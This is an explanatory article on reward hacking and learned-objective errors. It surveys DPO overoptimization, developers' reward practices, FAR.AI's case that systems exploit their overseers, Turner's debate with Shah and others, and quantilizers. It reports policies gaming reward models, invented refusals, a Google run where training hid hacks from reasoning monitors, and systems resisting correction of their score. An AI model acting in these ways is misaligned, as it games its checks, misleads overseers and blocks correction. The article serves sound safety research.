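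The method can also change the policy greatly. With β at 0.1, matching a 73% preference between two answers requires multiplying the ratio of their probabilities by e^10, or about 22,000.

Experiments have since confirmed that DPO overoptimizes. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues trained models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and found that quality rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the reference model. In some runs, quality began to fall before training had completed one pass through the comparisons. The curves resembled those for ordinary reward models.

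The cause is somewhat different, however, because DPO fits the policy to a limited set of comparisons. The policy's behaviour on everything else depends on how the network generalizes, not on a search for answers that a flawed score overrates. This is good evidence for premise 1, that a function fitted to finite data makes errors elsewhere, but weak evidence about whether a search would find the worst of those errors.

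### What developers do now

The biggest change in practice has been to rely less on learned rewards. To train its reasoning model R1 on mathematics and programming, the Chinese company DeepSeek used fixed rules that checked the final answer or ran the code. DeepSeek explained in its 2025 report that it avoided neural reward models for these tasks because it had found that policies could exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining them would take extra computation.

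DeepSeek still used learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, which no program can check. It found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking, so in the last stage of training it included them for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, a form of early stopping applied to one part of the reward.

Other developers have made a similar division. In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2 model with checkable rewards where it could, and elsewhere had the model judge its own answers against written criteria. It kept updating the judge using results from the checkable tasks. DeepSeek's V3.2, from late 2025, used rules for reasoning tasks and a judge model for general prompts, each of which had its own rubric. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update shows that learned signals and user ratings also shaped ChatGPT in 2025. American companies publish much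 less detail about their rewards, so the published methods may not be typical.

A program that checks answers can also have loopholes, and policies exploit them. But these loopholes are mistakes in a written rule, not errors in a function fitted to data, and people can read the rule and correct it. The argument about learned objectives no longer applies directly where checkable rewards have replaced learned ones. It still applies to writing, advice and conversation, where developers depend on judges like those that policies exploited in the rubric experiments.

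The KL penalty remains common but is no longer universal. In October 2025, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* still described it as widely adopted. DeepSeek trained the first version of R1 with a very small penalty (β = 0.001) and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the policy moved more than how far it could eventually go. ByteDance and its partners dropped the penalty from DAPO, a training method they published in 2025, arguing that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it began. For V3.2, DeepSeek varied the penalty's strength by subject and reported that a weak penalty, or none, could work better in mathematics.

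This pattern makes sense if the penalty mainly protects against errors in the score. A rule that checks a numerical answer against the correct one has few errors to exploit, so the penalty only restricts the policy. A learned judge has many more, so removing the penalty may let the policy exploit them.

### Training pressure on a model's reasoning

Another way to catch an exploit is to read the reasoning a model writes before its answer, since models often write there that they are taking a shortcut. This works only if training has not taught the model to leave such remarks out. Google has measured this effect in a run that put direct training pressure on a model's written reasoning.

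Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run that did not contribute to any production model. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from training, the model's mentions of its hacks stayed roughly constant, so direct pressure on the reasoning probably caused the decline.

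If hacks increased in line with those features, 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end, and the unmentioned ones would have risen from about 11 to 46. Someone who looked only for suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

It is unclear whether a learned judge or a fixed rule applied the pressure, so the run is not clear evidence about adversarial inputs. It does show that training can make a policy mention a behaviour less often without reducing the behaviour.

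Even when the reward ignores a model's reasoning, training may still put some pressure on it. FAR.AI's essay points out that a company will rarely abandon an expensive model because it failed one check, and is more likely to adjust the training and try again. Each attempt gives the model another chance to pass without having improved.

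## What the argument implies for an AI system's learned values

Most experiments so far have tested learned scores that developers used to train a policy. An AI system might also use such a score after training, to choose between plans or to block some of its own actions. The same flaw has different consequences in each case. Experiments inform the debate about what this means for an AI system's values but cannot settle it, because much depends on what the trained system is trying to do, which its outputs alone don't reveal.

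### Three uses of a flawed score

Suppose developers train a model to rate how clean a room is from camera images. The model assigns its highest score to a room where a white sheet covers the mess, because the training photographs included no rooms like that.

If developers train a cleaning robot on a score that mistakenly rewards covering the mess, the flaw matters only if the robot covers the mess at some point during training. Training then makes that behaviour more common, and the robot may keep the habit after the developers have discarded the score. The robot can learn this without knowing or caring about the score. The policies that answered every question with "Thought Process:" likewise learned to do so just because it earned reward.

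If the finished robot uses the score to plan, it predicts the results of many plans and carries out the one that scores highest. It could cover the mess the first time its search includes that plan, even if it never did so in training. The planners that Tian and colleagues tested worked this way, and longer searches led to more failures on the door task.

The robot could also use the score as a filter to block any plan whose predicted result scores too low. The sheet would pass the filter, but the filter gives the robot no reason to use the sheet. The filter's protection depends on where the plans come from. Suppose it blocks 99.9% of harmful plans. A robot that proposes one plan at a time, with 1% of its proposals harmful, would carry out a harmful one about once in 100,000 proposals. A planner that ranks a million plans, 10,000 of them harmful, would have about ten harmful plans left after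 filtering. If those ten outrank the good plans, the planner will choose one of them every time.

### FAR.AI's case that systems will exploit their overseers

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* mainly concerns the first use. The table shows how the paper rates the ability and incentive to exploit a helper model under five groups of alignment methods. Ability depends on the computation available for finding an exploit and on access to the helper, which can range from a rough idea of how it works to a full copy of its weights.

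| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Scalable oversight uses AI systems to help people judge work they could not judge alone, for example by having the systems debate each other. It can catch a trick that fools only the person, but not one that also fools the AI helper. The risk of such tricks is high because the helper still provides the training signal.

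Imitation learning trains a model to copy examples, so there is no score to inflate. The closest equivalent to reward hacking is copying the examples too exactly, which is fairly harmless. However, FAR.AI expected the method to reach only about human performance. Iterated distillation and amplification tries to go further by having an imitating model split a hard question among copies of itself, then training a new model to give the combined answer directly. Training gives the model no incentive to ask its copies questions that make them fail. But it has good information about its own weaknesses, and one bad answer can cause errors in the rest.

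Auditing tools inspect a model without training it. The model may know little about the tests and has only indirect control over its weights, which some of the tools examine. Its incentive to exploit them is still rated medium, because developers may adjust training after a failed check. All the ratings in the table are subjective, but the top rows are consistent with later training runs, in which policies exploited both reward models and judges.

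Spending more computation on checking may not be enough. FAR.AI's first adversary for the Go program KataGo won 99% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, but lost once KataGo searched 32 positions per move. The later adversary, which used the ring of stones, still won 76% of games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, although searching 2,048 makes KataGo far stronger than any human. Looking ahead fixed the shallow error that the first adversary exploited but not the deeper one that the later adversary exploited, and FAR.AI suggested that amplifying an overseer could have the same limits.

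FAR.AI also considered the objection that such errors are just incompetence. KataGo struggles with positions that require careful counting, so perhaps today's vulnerable systems only imitate intelligence, and a truly intelligent system would not have these flaws. FAR.AI found this plausible but was deeply uncertain. It replied that people may have adversarial inputs too, which are harder to find because experiments on people are expensive and brains are hard to inspect. For example, some cults have persuaded members to give up their possessions, freedom and even lives. FAR.AI also thought that anyone who expected powerful AI soon should doubt that robustness would arrive first, because progress on robustness had been slow over the previous decade.

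Later results partly support the objection. Models that are better at ordinary judging are sometimes more robust, but developers can't count on it. In Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric experiments, a stronger judge credited far less false progress than a weaker one. But Zhang and colleagues fooled a top-ranked reward model with gibberish, and the larger Qwen judges accepted empty openings more often than the smaller ones.

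FAR.AI found some hope in the history of cryptography. For decades, code-breakers defeated every cipher they studied seriously. The Data Encryption Standard, introduced in 1975, was broken in 1999, largely because its keys were short. Its successor, adopted in 2001, was still believed secure in practice when FAR.AI wrote in 2023. Defenders of AI systems might eventually gain a similar advantage, particularly once more money depends on the systems' security and AI speeds up the research.

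One weakness of the comparison is that cryptographers can specify exactly what a cipher must do, while developers train reward models because they can't specify what they want. Even if defenders eventually win, developers will need reliable overseers before then, while they train the systems that are supposed to help find the solution.

### Turner's case against systems that seek high ratings

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, drew a different conclusion in a series of essays from 2022, the first written with Garrett Baker. He agreed that a clever system could probably fool any grader people managed to build. He was about 95% confident of this for a system as intelligent as its grader, and 90% confident even if the grader was somewhat smarter. But he argued that the problem came from a particular design, in which one part of a system grades plans and another part proposes them with the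 main or only goal of getting a high grade. The grader can be a calculation inside the system's own planning, so the argument doesn't depend on the system tampering with equipment.

Turner illustrated the difference with two imaginary children whose mother wants them to work hard and behave well at school. The first, "evaluation-child", wants to carry out whatever plan his model of his mother would rate highest. The second, "value-child", wants to work hard and behave well. At first, they act alike. Then evaluation-child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and that she unconsciously gives higher ratings to plans that involve being near the gym. He starts spending more time there and less on his work.

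As evaluation-child becomes more intelligent, he looks for larger errors in his model of his mother. He might discover that drawing strange symbols on a blackboard and tilting his head at a certain angle makes the model return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Value-child has no reason to look for such a plan. If he thought of it, he would reject it because it involves no hard work.

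Turner made a similar argument about systems that search every possible plan for the one with the highest expected value. If a system can take any of ten actions at each of 100 steps, it has 10^100 plans to rate. Some of those plans will confuse or manipulate whatever rates them. In one of Turner's examples, simulated people spend 5,000 years judging how many diamonds a plan would produce. Some sequence of actions would damage their thinking and make them return a huge number, and a search of every plan would find it.

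The optimizer's curse also affects someone choosing between three research projects, but it usually does little harm there. Turner claims that searching all plans makes the curse as strong as possible. He noted that a robust grader seems no easier to specify for planting flowers or moving a strawberry than for human values, and he took this as a sign that the difficulty comes from the design rather than the complexity of the goal.

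Turner's criticism does not apply to using a grader in training. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* compares a training score to a chisel, which does not have to look like the statue. Rewarding a robot for putting away rubbish strengthens the computations that led it to do so, which need not include a desire for reward. On this view, a score with many adversarial inputs could still train a system with good values, but a score that is the system's goal has to be right about every plan the system could think of.

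He described values as collections of small influences on decisions, each active in certain situations. Someone who values candy has thousands of these and would still value candy after losing a few. The influences guide the person's search for plans, but the person does not try to maximize them. A system that could think about its own thinking would also foresee that searching for the plan it would rate highest would lead it to fool itself. If it wanted diamonds, it would avoid such a search, since fooling itself would produce fewer diamonds.

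### Whether instilling values avoids the problem

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the problem returns in another form. Any method uses some information about what is good to decide which plans a system will favour. If that process goes slightly wrong, a capable system will pursue the wrong thing effectively. Shah imagined an "almost-value-child" who values challenging work, so he enrols in harder and harder courses and his grades keep getting worse. His mother doesn't get what she wanted, even though he deceives nobody.

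Shah also argued that instilling the right values requires much the same accurate judgment as building a good grader. If a system in training holds a picture of diamonds in front of its camera and its developers reward it because they think the diamonds are real, they may train it to want pictures of diamonds. To avoid this, they would need to understand what the system had done and why, and a grader with that understanding would also be much harder to fool. It could evaluate the system's reasoning as well as the finished plan, and reject plans that made the system smarter without improving the grader.

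Turner answered that values do not have to be perfect. People love their mothers in different ways and for changing reasons, and small differences don't turn love into something else. Shah agreed that losing one small influence would do little harm, but he worried about influences that point in the wrong direction. For example, an influence toward anything that looks like a pretty, transparent rock might lead a powerful system to fill the universe with quartz.

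The disagreement is partly about how accurate the judgments must be. Shah called his argument loose and allowed that an 80% solution might be enough to instill values, while a grader that serves as a goal might need one better than 99%. That would be a large practical advantage for Turner's approach. Charles Foster, who defended the approach, argued similarly that a system that wants diamonds has to acquire one correct goal, whereas a system that wants high ratings needs both the intended goal and a grader that it can't exploit. By the end of their exchange, Foster accepted that the advantage was not obvious but still thought it likely on balance.

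The training runs described earlier weaken Turner's position but don't refute it. A training score only has to be right about behaviour that occurs in training, but in several runs reinforcement learning itself led policies to outputs that the score overrated. Training on such a score may give a system the wrong values even if the finished system never pursues a high score.

Shah also questioned how different the two designs are. Turner had sketched a diamond-seeking system in code. It samples five possible changes to its plan, accepts one that raises its own estimate of the plan's value, and repeats this until it finds no improvement. Shah thought this looked like an ordinary planner, the kind Turner's argument was supposed to rule out. The program does compare scores, and a long enough run could reach an overrated plan. Any protection has to come from the kinds of changes it considers or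 from how well it foresees its own mistakes, and Turner specified little about either in the sketch.

Turner answered that planning with a grader is different from wanting high grades. Someone who compares five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds the most fun is trying to have fun, and the rating is only a means to that. He would not want to be given the plan he would rate highest of all possible plans, because he would suspect a trick. An agent that wants high grades, like evaluation-child, would be delighted to have it. Researchers could in principle test for this difference in behaviour.

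### Whose mistake counts

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for ideas about AI safety, argued that the AI, not its designer, decides what counts as adversarial. Suppose a designer wants diamonds and builds a system that values diamonds as the system understands them. The system then finds an easy way to make something that fits its own concept but not the designer's. It would regard what the designer sees as an edge-case exploit as a clever way to make diamonds, so its wish to avoid fooling itself would offer no protection.

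Byrnes thought that Turner was really objecting to simple, unchanging graders that face an enormous range of plans. After they talked, Turner concluded that his own unclear writing had caused much of the apparent disagreement, and he revised his definition to cover only systems whose main or only goal is the grade. In answer to a similar objection, he had compared the situation to a parent who likes latte and a child who likes mocha. The child is not searching for drinks that the parent would overrate. Turner accepted that a system with very different values could be disastrous, but he considered that a separate problem from the optimizer's curse.

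The distinction matters to developers because the two problems may need different solutions. It is less reassuring to the people the system affects, because avoiding self-deception can keep a system faithful to its values but can't correct values that were wrong from the start.

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, doubted that a system would reliably avoid fooling itself. People do not set out to deceive themselves, yet they invent religions, ideologies and philosophies that lead them badly astray. Turner suggested that in most such cases, other people are trying to persuade the victim. Dai replied that many come from people honestly trying to answer hard questions. If misleading ideas are common enough that people find them with limited searching, an AI system that did as much thinking as a whole society might find at least as many.

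Turner agreed that people sometimes fall for such ideas and said that Dai's examples had raised his estimate of how common they are. But he maintained that stumbling on them is much less dangerous than searching for them on purpose. The amount of searching still matters, since even a rare kind of misleading plan is likely to turn up in a long enough search. Avoiding suspicious kinds of plans would make a system safer only if it could recognize them in advance.

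### Limited optimization

Another response is to keep the flawed score but optimize it less. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-scoring plans instead of always taking the top one. It works as follows:

1. Choose a base distribution, which gives each plan a starting probability. For example, it might describe the plans that a careful person would be likely to suggest.
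2. Rank the plans by score.
3. Keep the best-scoring plans that together make up a fraction q of the base probability.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

No plan can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The average harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be if plans were picked directly from the base distribution. This holds for any kind of harm, so developers do not need to know where the score's errors are. Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit, with n in place of 1/q.

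The drawback is weaker optimization. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is harmful but outscores every good plan. Suppose also that the score is exactly right about the rest, whose quality is normally distributed.

| Fraction kept (q) | Chance of a harmful plan | Average quality of the good plans chosen, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 1.8 |
| 1% | 1% | 2.7 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 3.4 |
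| 0.01% | 100% | – |

Lowering q from 10% to 0.1% nearly doubles the gain in quality but makes a harmful choice 100 times as likely. The risk also builds up over repeated decisions. With q at 1%, a system that made 100 independent choices would have a 63% chance of picking at least one harmful plan.

Turner asked where the base distribution would come from and how developers would choose q. If every sequence of actions were equally likely, most plans would be useless, and harmful plans might make up most of the best-scoring fraction for any q. A base distribution learned from people would be safer, but its best plans might not be much better than what people already do. One commenter on Turner's essays described quantilizing as a dial that trades capability for safety without solving the underlying problem.

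A satisficer, which accepts any plan whose score is good enough, does not have the quantilizer's guarantee. If it picks uniformly at random from all the plans above its threshold, most of those plans could be harmful. Capping the score does not help either if many bad plans reach the cap.

Dai also worried that a system that optimizes less might lose to an equally well-resourced one that optimizes as hard as it can, so a safe design might not stay in use. Turner thought the system that optimizes less was more likely to win, because one that considers every plan has to spend effort defending itself against its own search. This may be true of a search over all plans, but developers can choose any level of optimization short of that. They would still be tempted to choose a smaller q whenever the average result improved and the rare failures had not yet appeared.

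### From a flawed score to a catastrophe

The argument supports a catastrophic risk only if three conditions hold, none of which a flawed score guarantees: the system's training or search can reach an error, the error's results are extremely harmful, and people fail to correct it in time.

The claim that optimization can reach a learned objective's errors has the most evidence behind it. Ordinary training has led policies to empty answers, invented refusals and flattery. When the score is used in training, such behaviour does harm only if it persists in the finished system and appears in situations where it matters. A system that uses its score to choose plans can reach a new error after release, so its developers may have had no chance to see the behaviour before it does harm.

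The cases described here have done limited harm so far. Most of the policies wasted a training run or gave worse answers. FAR.AI's definition of solved robustness allows for losses like these. Under it, an AI system could count as robust even if attackers could permanently trick it into giving them 10% more in a trade. They could even divert most of the system's resources temporarily, provided that they eventually ran out of tricks and did no lasting damage. A catastrophe requires a system powerful enough to do something that people can't undo, and an error that leads it to do so.

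It is hard to predict whether errors in a system's learned values will be corrected. OpenAI began to withdraw the sycophantic GPT-4o within days, but people in experiments by Wen and colleagues approved many wrong answers. FAR.AI suggested that a system might learn to detect and resist exploitation while in use, but warned that this would also let attackers influence what it learned.

Outsiders could also find an error that the system's own search would never reach. FAR.AI considered a powerful, well-meaning system that hostile governments or other AI systems could trick into acting against people's interests. Threats of retaliation might deter such attacks, as they do between nuclear powers, but the source of a cyberattack is much harder to identify than that of a missile.

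The three conditions are also linked, so multiplying separate probabilities for them could understate the risk. A more capable system can search more plans, do more damage and make its mistakes harder to notice. It may also have a reason to prevent correction. If it judges the future by its present score, it will usually rate a plan that lets people replace that score low, since the replacement would steer it toward other outcomes. Shah and Foster agreed that a system with its own values would have a similar reason to protect them, so Turner's preferred design would not remove this danger if the values were wrong.
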